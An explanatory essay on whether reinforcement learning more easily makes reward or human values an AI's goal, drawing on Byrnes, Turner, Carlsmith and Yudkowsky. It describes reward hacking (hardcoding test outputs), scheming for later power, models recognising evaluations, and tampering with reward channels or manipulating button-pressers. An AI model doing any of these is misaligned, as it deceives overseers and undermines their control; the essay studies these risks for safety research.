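# Is the reward signal an easier goal to train into an AI than human values?

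## The two candidate goals and what "easier" could mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, something scores the result with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play Go and controllers that balance poles. Since the early 2020s, AI companies have also used it on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

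Reward shapes an AI's behaviour, but its effect on the AI's goals is less clear. A system trained this way may act as if it were pursuing a goal, and AI safety researchers disagree about what that goal will be. One candidate is the reward itself, in which case the AI would do good work because good work scores well. The other is whatever the designers had in mind when they chose the scores, usually called "human values" for short. Some researchers think reward would be much easier to train in, because it is simple and present in every round of training. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "reward", "human values" and "easier" mean, and people use all three terms loosely.

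### How reinforcement learning works

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the method with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat repeatedly reads the temperature (the state) and turns the heater on or off (the action). It gets a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that determines which action to take at a given temperature. At first the policy is nearly random and the temperature swings wildly. Training runs over many episodes, each a stretch of behaviour with one reward or one running total of rewards. The policy gradually shifts towards turning the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

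In symbols, training searches for the policy π that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, E is an average over the ways an episode might go, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula describes the search for a policy, not the policy that the search finds. For example, the policy Lambert gives for the thermostat is "heater on if the temperature is below 70, otherwise off", which doesn't mention reward.

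A language model is a policy too, as *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) sets out: it takes a prompt and produces a response. In the standard set-up, Lambert explains, one prompt and one response make a complete episode, and a single reward covers the whole response. Training also starts from a pretrained model, one that has already learned to predict enormous quantities of human text, where the thermostat started from nothing. To stop the model from drifting too far from that starting point, engineers usually subtract a penalty:

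$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The last term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and β sets how large the penalty for that distance is. Starting from a pretrained model matters a great deal to the dispute, because pretraining exposes the model to the concepts of honesty, grading and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward.

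The grader is the person, program or model that produces the reward. Many set-ups also contain a critic, or value function, a learned component that predicts how much reward a situation will bring. The update uses this prediction as a baseline, making an action more likely if it turns out better than the average action in that situation and less likely if it turns out worse. Credit assignment means working out which features or actions were responsible for a reward, and it is imprecise when a response of several hundred words receives a single number.

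Some systems have no critic. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, contrasts two common algorithms. PPO trains a critic, or value model, alongside the policy, while GRPO has no critic and compares each response with a group of others to the same prompt. Even in PPO, the critic only helps compute updates. Some theoretical arguments about reward concern a different kind of agent, whose critic evaluates plans and so helps choose what to do.

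### A coding assistant

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant, and a user asks it for a function that merges two customer lists and removes the duplicates. A test suite runs the function on twenty prepared inputs and gives 1 if every output is right and 0 otherwise. A rating model, which is a second network, scores the general quality of the whole reply between 0 and 1. The reward is the sum of the two scores. If four attempts at the task earn 1.8, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5, their average is 1.2, so an algorithm like GRPO makes replies like the first two more probable and replies like the last two less probable.

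Both parts have counterparts in practice. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes rewards from a deterministic checker, such as a suite of unit tests. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the standard way to train a rating model, in which people compare pairs of replies and the model learns to rate the preferred one higher. Lambert reports that the last stage of training for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 combined checkable rewards on reasoning problems with preference models for general quality.

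*Soft-SVeRL* describes checkable rewards as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the policy. That seems fair for a mathematics problem with one right answer, but it is too generous for a test suite. A function can pass all twenty tests by recognising the inputs and returning stored outputs, without merging any customer lists.

### Scoring well, cheating, and caring about the score

That function is an example of reward hacking. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define the term as gaining high reward by exploiting a mismatch between the rewards and what the designer prefers. In one of their examples, human judges rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The policy learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera, where it appeared to be grasping the ball.

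The term "reward hacking" describes how an AI gets reward without specifying its motive. The AI might have stored the outputs because it worked out what the grader checks. It might equally have copied expected outputs into the code out of a habit that earlier rewards strengthened, without thinking about a grader.

Whether a system cares about reward depends on why it acts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model can consistently earn high reward without doing either, as the thermostat does. Here, a reward-seeker is similarly an AI that represents the reward or the grader and picks actions because it expects them to score well.

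Another definition is purely behavioural. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a "reward optimizer" by what it reliably chooses when it can't have both the reward and the completed task. It would rather have the reward for eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the reward. For the coding assistant, the choice would be between full marks for an empty file and no marks for a working function. An agent could pass Turner's test with no inner representation of reward, so the two definitions can classify the same agent differently, though they will probably pick out much the same systems among models that have read about graders. A reader's comment on *Reward button alignment* (2025), an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, compares such an agent to an employee who does a boring job for the money and would happily take the money without the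 job.

Counting hacks is therefore a poor way to count reward-seekers. With a sound grader, a reward-seeker does honest work because honest work earns a high score.

An AI may also want a high score for the sake of something else. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "schemer" for a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer pursues reward skilfully for as long as that serves its real goal, so someone who tried to make reward the final goal and got a schemer instead might not notice the failure for some time.

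### Outer and inner alignment

Researchers divide the problem of giving an AI the intended goal into outer and inner alignment. Byrnes, in *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026), defines both for an agent with a critic, the part that estimates how much reward a plan would bring. Outer alignment holds when the reward function gives higher rewards for doing what the designer intends. Inner alignment holds when the critic's estimate agrees with the reward the plan would bring. The terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which applied them to a somewhat different picture of training. Under a broader definition that also fits systems without a critic, inner alignment holds when the trained AI's own goal agrees with the target its designers meant to install.

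In the coding example, outer alignment fails if the test suite doesn't include two different customers with the same name. A function that merges two such customers into one then gets full marks, so training pushes the model towards writing it.

Inner alignment can fail even when the reward is correct. Ngo and colleagues describe a toy environment that rewarded agents for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the experimenters made keys more common than boxes, the agents still competently collected keys, even though most were now useless for opening boxes. Key-collecting was a proxy, something that goes along with the intended target in training but can diverge from it later.

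These definitions already give reward one advantage. To train honesty into a model by reinforcement, designers need a reward that tracks honesty, and then they need the model to learn honesty rather than one of its proxies. To make reward itself the goal, they need only the second step, because the reward signal matches itself by definition. I suspect much of the appeal of the claim that reward is easier comes from this difference. But skipping the first step doesn't help designers get what they want if reward was only a stand-in for it.

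### What "reward" might name

The coding example could also include an engineer who glances at each result and presses a button to release the score to the training program. At least four things could then be called reward, and an AI that cared about one of them would sometimes act differently from an AI that cared about another.

| What "reward" names | In the coding example | Behaviour that would reveal the goal |
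|---|---|---|
| The number used in the update | The 1.8 that enters the training program | Altering the stored number after the grader has judged the code bad |
| The grader's verdict | The judgement of the test suite and the rating model | Writing to the rating model's tastes when no update will follow |
| A button press | The engineer's visible act | Talking or tricking the engineer into pressing |
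| Passing the tests | Twenty correct outputs | Making the tests pass after the user has said they no longer matter |

Researchers define rewards and graders broadly. Carlsmith applies "reward" to whatever feedback signal the training process uses to compute its updates. Højmark and colleagues count both the reward model used in training and a monitor that watches a finished product as graders. The definition matters after training because ordinary use involves no updates and no reward number. An AI that cared strictly about the number would then have nothing to aim at, while an AI that cared about verdicts might keep looking for a judge to please.

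Passing the tests is the borderline case, since it is nearly the same as doing the task. If it counts as "reward", showing that models pursue reward is easy but establishes little. Training could also produce any one of these similar goals instead of the others.

### What "human values" might name

The most modest reading of "human values" is what the user wants, which here is a function that merges the lists correctly, including in the cases the tests leave out. A second reading is a set of traits such as honesty and kindness. An honest assistant would tell the user that it could not handle customers who share a name, even if admitting this lowered its rating. The most ambitious reading is what people would want if they had better information and more time to think, which might include a view on whether the company should combine those customer records at all.

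Byrnes lists three similar targets for an AI: trying to do what its supervisor wants it to be trying to do, sharing the supervisor's values, or sharing the collective values of humanity. He treats which of them is right as an open question. He also stresses that understanding any of these goals is different from adopting it. An AI might predict perfectly well what the user hopes for and have no inclination to bring it about.

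People call human values complex because nobody can write them down as a short rule. Lambert traces the use of human feedback in training to this difficulty. People's preferences are often hard to express, so engineers collect comparisons between replies and let a model infer the pattern. No programmer has a function that returns 1 for a kind reply and 0 for an unkind one, whereas the reward in the coding example takes a single addition to compute. Values also qualify each other. For example, honesty is a reason to share relevant information, but privacy is a reason to withhold another customer's home address even when it is relevant.

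It is easy to bias the comparison by accident through the choice of definitions. The gap is widest when reward is given its simplest reading (a number) and human values their most demanding one (humanity's considered judgement). Comparing the grader's verdict with what the user wants makes the gap much narrower, because a verdict that includes a rating model's quality score is itself complicated to predict.

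### Three senses of "easier"

One goal may be easier than another because a network needs to store less information to have it. Carlsmith observes that capable models will need detailed representations of honesty, human values and reward to understand their situation, whatever their motives are. A goal can then reuse a concept the model already has, and the only extra information needed is a pointer from the goal to that concept. Carlsmith makes this point while comparing schemers with other models, but it also applies directly to comparing reward with human values. The complexity of human values when someone writes them out from scratch is therefore a poor guide to how much extra information a model that has already learned them would need to have them as its goal.

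"Easier" can also mean more likely to result from training. This depends on credit assignment, the order in which the model learns things, and what happens to accompany reward during training. Turner points out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with it. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, training that favours reaching the goal also favours reaching red objects. A goal can be very simple and still be unlikely to result from training. For example, "write as little code as possible" is a very simple goal, but training would soon remove it from the coding assistant because empty files fail tests.

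Finally, a goal may be easier to verify after training. Ordinary good behaviour is almost no help here because, as Højmark and colleagues note, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developers' intentions act the same way when the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to make the model believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend, and then see which it follows. Reward seems slightly easier to verify, because designers can change what the grader rewards but not what honesty is. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised such set-ups as tests and answered accordingly, and a schemer has a strong reason to imitate whichever goal its designers are checking for.

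### The claim at its strongest

The most careful version of the claim, in Byrnes's *Reward button alignment*, is fairly narrow. It concerns agents with a critic that evaluates plans, and it assumes that the agent already understands the world well and can see some striking event, such as a button press, reliably and immediately before each reward. Credit assignment then has an obvious event to associate with the reward, whereas a desire to be helpful has no such single event. Byrnes calls this inner alignment on "easy mode", but he still calls the overall plan terrible, because an AI that wants the button pressed has a motive to seize it.

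The general claim is that when a capable learner sees an obvious sign that always accompanies reward, training can make that sign its goal more reliably than it can make any abstract human value its goal. Byrnes defends this claim for the agents he describes. Turner, whose argument covers policy-gradient methods such as PPO, holds that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Because those computations are mostly about the task, he concludes that a trained agent will not come to care primarily about reward. The third position starts from Carlsmith's observation that a pretrained model can already represent both honesty and reward, and concludes that reward's simplicity gives it little advantage.

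## The case that reward is the easier goal to install

Byrnes's claim is about an AI that builds a model of the world, thinks of plans, carries out the ones its critic rates highly, and keeps learning for as long as it runs. Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies brain algorithms as a research fellow at Astera, thinks the human brain works roughly like this. He calls an AI built on the same principles "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Because the critic's ratings determine which plans the AI carries out, making such an AI want something means getting the critic to rate plans highly when they lead to that thing.

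### Setting up the reward button

*Reward button alignment* describes a scheme in which the reward function is wired to a physical button. Someone presses the button a few times, and each press gives the AI a large reward. The programmers can then offer to press it again if the AI writes a working app or improves a solar cell. Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug, which people and animals want again after a few hits.

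The AI should already understand the world fairly well before the first press of the reward button, for instance from watching videos in a closed training environment. Byrnes explains in *The technical alignment problem* that credit for a reward can only go to concepts the AI already has. An AI with no concept of a person pressing a button would have to attach the reward to something else, perhaps a patch of red in the camera image.

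Next, the programmers weaken or remove motives that compete with the button. Some learning systems get an extra reward for discovering new things, which encourages them to explore. That reward has to be much smaller than the reward from the button, or it could outweigh it. It is safer to switch off every source of reward except the button and reset the critic to zero. Byrnes thinks this need not make the AI less capable.

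The button presses have to be real. Telling the AI about the button isn't enough, just as nobody gets addicted to a drug by hearing that it exists. The AI also has to see each press, perhaps through a video feed, so that a recognisable event comes just before the reward.

Finally, the programmers should build a record of pressing the button when they said they would. The presses make the AI want the button pressed, but only the record gives it reason to expect a press for writing the app. Without that trust, the AI could want the button pressed and still ignore its instructions.

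Byrnes thinks this need not take an enormous number of presses. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, needed millions of rewards to get very good at Go, but he regards that as a limitation of AlphaZero and not of reinforcement learning in general. Someone who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can work out how to get back there, including booking a table and finding a bus that avoids the roadworks, because they already know how to plan and the meal gave them something to plan for. Similarly, he says, a trainer has to reward a dog for many small steps towards walking on its hind legs because nobody can explain to the dog what earns the reward, whereas an AI that understands English can simply be told.

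### What the AI would want

In this scheme the AI wants the button pressed. Byrnes distinguishes this from wanting reward, just as wanting to eat when hungry differs from wanting the signal that eating sets off in the brain. He thinks the AI probably would not want reward as such, although he can't rule it out. So his argument supports the visible button press as the AI's goal much more than it supports the number in the computer's memory, though people call both "reward".

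In a variant of the plan, the AI would come to want different things even if the programmers gave exactly the same scores, because it would never see them press the button or react to its work. The programmers would pause the AI as soon as it sent an email, read the email, choose a score, and restart the AI with the reward arriving as if it came straight from pressing "send". Byrnes expects that sending a good email would then feel satisfying to the AI, as swallowing food does to a hungry person.

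This limits how far the argument extends to current language models. In ordinary training, the coding assistant from the previous section writes its reply, and the score of 1.8 goes directly into the update. The model doesn't see that number while it works. Its situation is much closer to the hidden button than to the visible one, although a model that has read about reinforcement learning may guess that a score is coming.

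Byrnes recommends neither version. He thinks the idea of a reward button should be thrown out entirely, and he wrote about it partly because he expects people to be tempted to try it. His views don't seem to have softened, since in July 2026 he published an FAQ titled "RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI". Byrnes claims only that programmers can make an AI want its reward button pressed if that is the result they want. Turner argues against a stronger claim, that every trained AI ends up wanting this.

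### Two reasons for calling it easy

One of Byrnes's two reasons for calling this inner alignment on "easy mode" is that the button press is an obvious event for credit assignment to pick out, whereas an abstract goal such as helpfulness has no such event.

The other reason is Byrnes's assumption that the button is secure enough that the AI has no workable way to seize it or manipulate the people who press it. This rules out cases in which the AI discovers a new option and changes its behaviour. But the same assumption would make any goal easier to install, so only salience gives the button an advantage over human values. An AI trained to be helpful, for example, would also be easier to keep helpful if it never came across a tempting alternative.

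Reward may also be the easier goal because the concept is more likely to stay well defined as the AI learns more. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes an AI whose goal is to do what its human wants. At first it thinks of the human as a single rational agent, which makes the goal well defined. Later it learns that people have contradictory desires that vary with the situation, and it is no longer clear what the goal refers to. He calls this an ontological crisis. A button press seems less vulnerable to this problem, because learning more about physics or psychology would rarely leave an AI unsure whether someone had pressed the button. However, an AI that could build a second button would have to decide whether that one counts.

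### How a critic learns to value the press

The learning rule behind the salience argument is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton described in 1988. The critic keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward will follow from a situation s. When the agent moves on to the next situation, s′, and receives a reward r on the way, the critic revises its estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

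The part in square brackets is the prediction error. It is the reward just received plus the critic's new estimate of future reward, discounted by γ as in the previous section, minus the critic's earlier estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that error each update corrects.

Let s be the moment when the AI sees someone press the button. Suppose the critic initially gives s a value of 0, α is 0.5, the reward is 10, and nothing of value comes afterwards, so V(s′) is 0. The first press produces an error of 10, and the critic corrects half of it, raising the value to 5. The second press produces an error of 5 and raises the value to 7.5. The third raises it to 8.75, and each later press closes half of the remaining gap to 10.

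Value also spreads backwards to earlier events. Suppose an engineer always walks over to the button before pressing it, the walk brings no reward of its own, and γ is 0.9. The critic updates its estimate for the walk using its current estimate for the press, which gives these numbers:

| Presses so far | Value of seeing the press | Value of seeing the engineer walk over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
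| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 6.19 |

The walk becomes valuable only because a press tends to follow it, so its value starts to grow later than the press's and levels off lower, at 9. Finishing an app would come even earlier than the walk, so it would get its value through two or three intermediate events. This is why it helps if the visible event comes immediately before the reward.

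With α at 0.01, the critic would need about 207 presses to reach 8.75, so the formula doesn't show that a few presses are enough. Byrnes bases his confidence that a handful would do on how quickly people and animals learn from intense experiences.

There is evidence that brains use something like this rule. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes the best-known experiment, which Schultz and colleagues published in 1997. Animals pressed a lever when a small light came on, then received juice. The firing of their midbrain dopamine neurons reflected the difference between the value they expected and the value they got, which corresponds to the term in square brackets.

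Neuroscientists have not fully settled this. *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, in The Transmitter, covers a newer study that traces the calculation to dopamine neurons and a particular type of cell in the nucleus accumbens. But Vijay Namboodiri, an associate professor of neurology at the University of California, San Francisco, says the results do not entirely rule out his rival model, in which dopamine neurons signal whether an event is causally related to a recent one. The button would probably gain value under either model, because pressing it causes the reward. The larger gap in the evidence is between brains and AI systems, whose designers can use other learning rules.

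### Why the button beats helpfulness

Salience matters most when several features could take the credit for a reward. Take a very simple critic that looks at two things at the moment a reward might arrive. B is 1 if someone pressed the button and 0 otherwise, and H is 1 if the AI truly helped the user and 0 otherwise. The critic's estimate is a weighted sum of the two:

$$V = w_B B + w_H H$$

The reward is 10 whenever someone presses the button and 0 otherwise. The engineer tries to press it when the AI has helped, but sometimes misjudges the work. When the AI has helped, the engineer presses the button in seven out of ten cases.

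If the critic could see only whether the AI had helped, the best it could do would be to predict the average reward of 7. It would then be wrong every time, by 3 when the engineer pressed the button and by 7 when the engineer didn't. If it can see both features, its total squared error over the ten cases is

$$7\,(10 - w_B - w_H)^2 + 3\,w_H^2$$

The first term covers the seven cases with a press, and the second covers the three without one. The second term is zero only when the weight on helping is zero, and the first is then zero only when the weight on the button is 10. So the critic that predicts best has all its weight on the button. Reward followed help 70% of the time, but helping gets no weight because the button predicted reward correctly every time.

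The critic takes many cases to reach these weights. If it starts with both weights at 0, then after each case it might adjust the weight of every feature present by half the error. The first time the engineer rewards a helpful reply, both weights rise to 5, because nothing yet distinguishes the two features. Next, the AI helps but the engineer doesn't press the button. The critic predicted a reward of 5 and the actual reward was 0, so it cuts the weight on helping to 2.5. The next time the AI helps and the engineer presses the button, the critic's prediction of 7.5 is too low, so both weights rise by 1.25. Over many cases the weights fluctuate, but the weight on the button rises towards 10 and the weight on helping falls towards 0. Early in training, then, the critic does place some value on helping.

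The outcome depends entirely on the engineer's three misses. If the engineer pressed the button exactly when the AI helped, any two weights that add up to 10 would fit perfectly, and a critic that started with both weights at zero would stop at 5 for each. So the more accurate the grader is, the less information training has to separate the grader's signal from what the grader is trying to reward.

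With a perfect grader, the result can depend on what the critic learned first. In Byrnes's set-up, the AI gets its first hits before anyone asks it to do a task, so the weight on the button is already near 10 when the tasks begin. The critic then predicts the reward almost exactly, which leaves almost no error to raise the weight on helping. Psychologists call this effect blocking. It would favour helpfulness instead if the critic had learned about helping first.

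An AI with zero weight on helping may still help, because helping can lead the engineer to press. The engineer hasn't yet decided whether to press when the AI chooses a plan, so a critic that counts only presses values each plan by its chance of leading to one. If a press is worth about 10, a plan to help that leads to a press 70% of the time is worth about 7. A plan to fool the engineer that worked 90% of the time would be worth about 9.

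The example favors helpfulness by giving the critic a direct and perfectly accurate reading of whether the AI truly helped, which a real critic would have to infer from what it can observe. But it also favors the button by assuming the AI can see the press, which isn't true of a model whose score goes straight into the update.

### Yudkowsky on shallow targets

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a broader claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He argues in item 19 that nobody knows how to use rewards, sensory inputs or loss functions (which calculate a number that training tries to make small) to point an AI's goals at particular things in the world. At best, he writes, current methods can aim at "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward". One example is whether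 a camera image shows a pressed button, which a program can calculate fairly directly from the pixels. Whether two customer lists have been merged correctly, however, is a fact about the world that the AI's inputs may not reveal.

A training process can use only the data it receives. If a real success and a convincing fake produce the same image and the same reward, they contribute the same information to the update. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a webcam. No known rule for judging webcam images guarantees the safety of people outside the frame, because too many different worlds could produce the same image.

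MIRI's list also points out that human graders err in regular, predictable ways, which strengthens the button example. The concept that best predicts their ratings therefore includes their errors. Suppose the engineer's three misses all came after replies in which the AI admitted that it couldn't handle some of the customers. A critic could then predict the ratings better by learning "what this engineer likes to hear", and honesty would count against a reply.

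Yudkowsky nevertheless doubts that reward is easy to install. In item 16 of the same list, he denies that training an AI on a precise target, even a very simple one, gives it that target as its goal. His example is evolution, which selected humans very strictly for reproductive success, yet humans invented contraception. He also qualifies item 19 with the phrase "insofar as the current paradigm works at all". Together, the two items imply that reward-like targets are easier to install than values about the world, but that attempts to install either will usually fail.

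The argument about data is not enough to support even this ranking. When real success and high reward coincide throughout training, the data favour neither. Yudkowsky accepts that people ended up caring at least partly about things in their environment, though he would call that an accident. In *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, Turner replies that nobody knows how to make trained agents reliably care about sense data or reward either. Someone who thinks reward is the easier goal therefore has to appeal to salience, the grader's errors or simplicity.

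### Accurate prediction and wireheading

Byrnes describes a Catch-22 in training the critic. If the critic learns to predict perfectly how much reward each plan will bring, it will correctly give its highest rating to breaking into the reward system and setting the number to its maximum, because that plan would produce the most reward. If its predictions remain imperfect, they disagree with the reward function, and by his definition the AI is inner misaligned.

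The button example shows both sides of the dilemma. Suppose the AI could overwrite the stored reward with a million. A perfectly accurate critic would rate a press at 10 and the overwriting plan at a million. A critic that has learned to value presses would rate the overwriting plan at zero because it involves no press. This second critic is badly wrong about reward, but its error keeps the AI working for presses. Byrnes's scheme relies on the critic staying wrong about a plan the AI has never tried, so it counts as inner alignment only if the intended target is the press rather than the reward function itself.

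Such an error can last even in an AI that understands its own wiring, because temporal-difference learning updates the critic on what the agent experiences, not on what it knows. Byrnes says he knows cocaine would give him intense feelings but feels no particular pull towards it, having never taken it. But if the AI overwrote the number even once, an update with α at 0.5 would raise the value of doing so from 0 to 500,000, so the scheme depends on the AI never making a first attempt.

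Byrnes proposes judging each update by whether it brings the critic's estimates closer to what the designers intended, rather than trying to maximise inner alignment. By that standard, an update that raises the critic's estimate of secret hacking is bad even though it makes the critic's predictions more accurate. This gives designers an aim but not a method, and Byrnes says they still need to find out how to prevent such updates.

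Some people would accept the risk of wireheading instead. They are optimistic about outer alignment because they think large datasets already capture much of what people value, and designers could use them to build a reward function that resists the common forms of cheating. They think it would then be foolish to end up with an AI that pursued some unrelated goal, so they would train the AI to match the good reward function as closely as possible. They would do this early, before the AI is very capable, so that it has a reason to protect the values it has already acquired.

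Predictability is a point in favour of this approach. Engineers who know that an AI is drawn to its reward can isolate the memory that stores the reward and watch for tampering. They can't prepare as well for a goal that nobody has thought of. A commenter on *Reward button alignment* suggested that aiming for reward-seekers might also help for a limited period, because they may be less likely than other AIs to scheme for long-term objectives.

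But the argument assumes the hardest part, a reward function that captures what people value. An AI that matches such a function will behave well in almost every situation except those in which it can tamper with the reward. If the function has gaps, matching it closely means exploiting them. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to turn a book-length account of ethical behaviour into code that produces the right rewards, and someone who agrees with him has little reason to take the trade. Relying on early values to prevent wireheading also conflicts with the purpose of this approach. An AI that refuses to tamper because it cares about something else has a critic that rates tampering too low, which is the inaccuracy the approach was meant to remove.

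### Whether the craving would stay the same

The comparison with drugs raises an objection, because people who are addicted often want to stop wanting the drug or to find a better one. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that an AI's desire for button presses might develop in equally strange ways as the AI became more intelligent. It might treat the craving as foreign to its other goals and try to remove it. It might seek the internal state that a press causes, or an exaggerated version that no real press could produce. Or it might try to reshape the world around ideas that happened to come up whenever someone pressed the button.

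In response to the objection, Byrnes suggests that people want to be free of an addiction because they have many other drives that compete with it. His set-up removes those other drives before the AI first presses the button. He compares this to clinical depression, in which music, company and curiosity all lose their appeal. An AI in that state would have no other drive to compete with its desire to press the button.

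As for better drugs, Byrnes expects the AI to make mistakes and correct them. It might start out wanting any red button pressed. It would then get someone to press a different red button, receive no reward and find the result disappointing. In terms of the formula, the critic predicted something like 8 and the reward was 0, so the value of other red buttons falls. Byrnes says the person objecting is imagining an AI that people train once and then release, while he is describing one that never stops learning. He thinks a few disappointments would be enough to teach it that only the real button counts.

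This answer works for mistakes that the AI can make and then regret. *Reward button alignment* acknowledges that predictions become much harder when an action is irreversible, such as self-modification, or when the AI deliberately avoids an experience that would change what it wants. Another commenter asks what an AI would endorse on reflection, since temporal-difference learning also attaches value to things that come before a press, such as the engineer walking over or the AI gaining useful knowledge. If the AI came to protect its current goals from further change, some of those values might outlast the desire that created them.

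Disappointment also corrects only mistakes that fail to bring reward. If the AI built its own button and connected it to its reward channel, pressing it would bring the full 10, and the critic would learn to value the new button as highly as the old one. Byrnes accepts that this could happen and relies on cybersecurity to keep the AI away from its own code and reward channel. He does not expect that protection to hold against a superintelligent AI.

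## The case that training does not make reward the goal

Byrnes describes how engineers could deliberately make an AI want its reward button pressed. Alex Turner, who did his PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning, thinks the common view of reinforcement learning as a way of building reward maximisers confuses what training does to an AI with what the AI wants. He used to hold this view himself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for instance, describes reinforcement learning as optimising an AI to get as much reward as possible in the future. This view leads many people to expect AIs to end up wanting reward even if nobody plans it.

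In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner predicts that AIs trained with deep reinforcement learning will not come to care mainly about reward for its own sake. He also argues that reward is the wrong kind of thing to be a goal, because it changes the AI and doesn't measure how good an outcome is. Even if he is right about what reward does, his prediction could be wrong.

### What one update does

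Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds like something anyone would want, with "cognition-updater". Suppose a trainer presses a cognition-updater button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is computing where the trash is and how to grip it, so the update strengthens its tendency to recognise and grab trash. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates. But no update has strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of updates, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seek the button.

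REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, makes this easier to see. After the agent takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, the algorithm changes the network's adjustable numbers, θ, by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The last factor gives the direction to change each number so that the same action becomes more likely in the same situation. The learning rate α sets the step size.

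Suppose the coding assistant can either merge the customer lists properly or return stored outputs. The network gives each option a score, called a logit, and turns the two logits into probabilities. If both logits are 0, each option has a probability of 0.50. The assistant happens to merge the lists, the tests pass, and the reward is 1. With α also at 1, the formula raises the logit for merging by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5. The probability of merging next time is then

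$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.73$$

A reward of 2 would have raised the action's probability to 0.88, a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.50, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 0.27. The reward only multiplies the update, which determines the update's size and whether it makes the action more or less likely. Afterwards the network contains two changed logits and no record of the reward. It could go through thousands of these updates without ever representing the reward.

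If the assistant had returned the stored outputs and passed, the same arithmetic would have raised the probability of cheating to 0.73. Reward hacking therefore remains a concern, and the formula shows only that an AI can learn to cheat without learning to want reward.

### Actions the agent never tries

The R in the formula is the reward for what the agent actually did. Suppose the assistant has a third option, overwriting the stored reward with a million, and has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing it in each episode. Over 10,000 episodes, there is about a 1% chance that it tries this at all. If it never does, the million never enters an update, and training proceeds exactly as it would if the option gave no reward.

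Textbooks prove that some reinforcement learning algorithms find the best possible policy, but the proofs assume that the algorithm takes every possibility into account. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table with a value for every situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to the ones that lead to it. If taking a drug on the other side of the world brought an enormous reward, an agent following the table would eventually go there. Turner answers people who cite these proofs by arguing that real agents won't explore every possibility, because one that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

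The same arithmetic shows that Turner's argument depends heavily on the assistant never tampering during training. If the probability of tampering stayed at one in a million for ten million episodes, the assistant would almost certainly try it at least once. With the plain formula, a single attempt would raise the logit for tampering by about a million, and the assistant would then do almost nothing else. (PPO limits how far a single update can move the policy, so the change would take longer.) An AI that understands its training program may also be much more likely to attempt tampering than one that stumbles on it by chance. Turner's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that tampering is inevitable, but it doesn't rule out tampering in a long training run with an insecure reward channel.

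To avoid early accidents, Turner advises keeping the reward button away from the AI until it can predict what pressing it would do. He expects that by then the AI will already care about something like putting trash away. It will see that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press the button and leave the trash on the floor, so it won't press it. He thinks this is roughly why most people don't let themselves become addicts.

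This relies on the AI adopting the task as a goal before it becomes interested in the button. In Byrnes's scheme, the AI gets its first presses before anyone gives it a task, and an AI that already wanted presses would have just as much reason to protect its goal of getting them.

### The reward need not resemble the goal

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner compares a reward function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs might start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer gives the treat to change the dog's later behaviour and doesn't care about lifted paws themselves.

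Older technical work on agents with limited computing power supports this. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* studied agents that couldn't plan far ahead or that made mistaken assumptions about their surroundings. A well-chosen reward function partly made up for these limits, and the best one often led to different behaviour than the designer's own objective would have. A designer could therefore better achieve that objective by rewarding something else.

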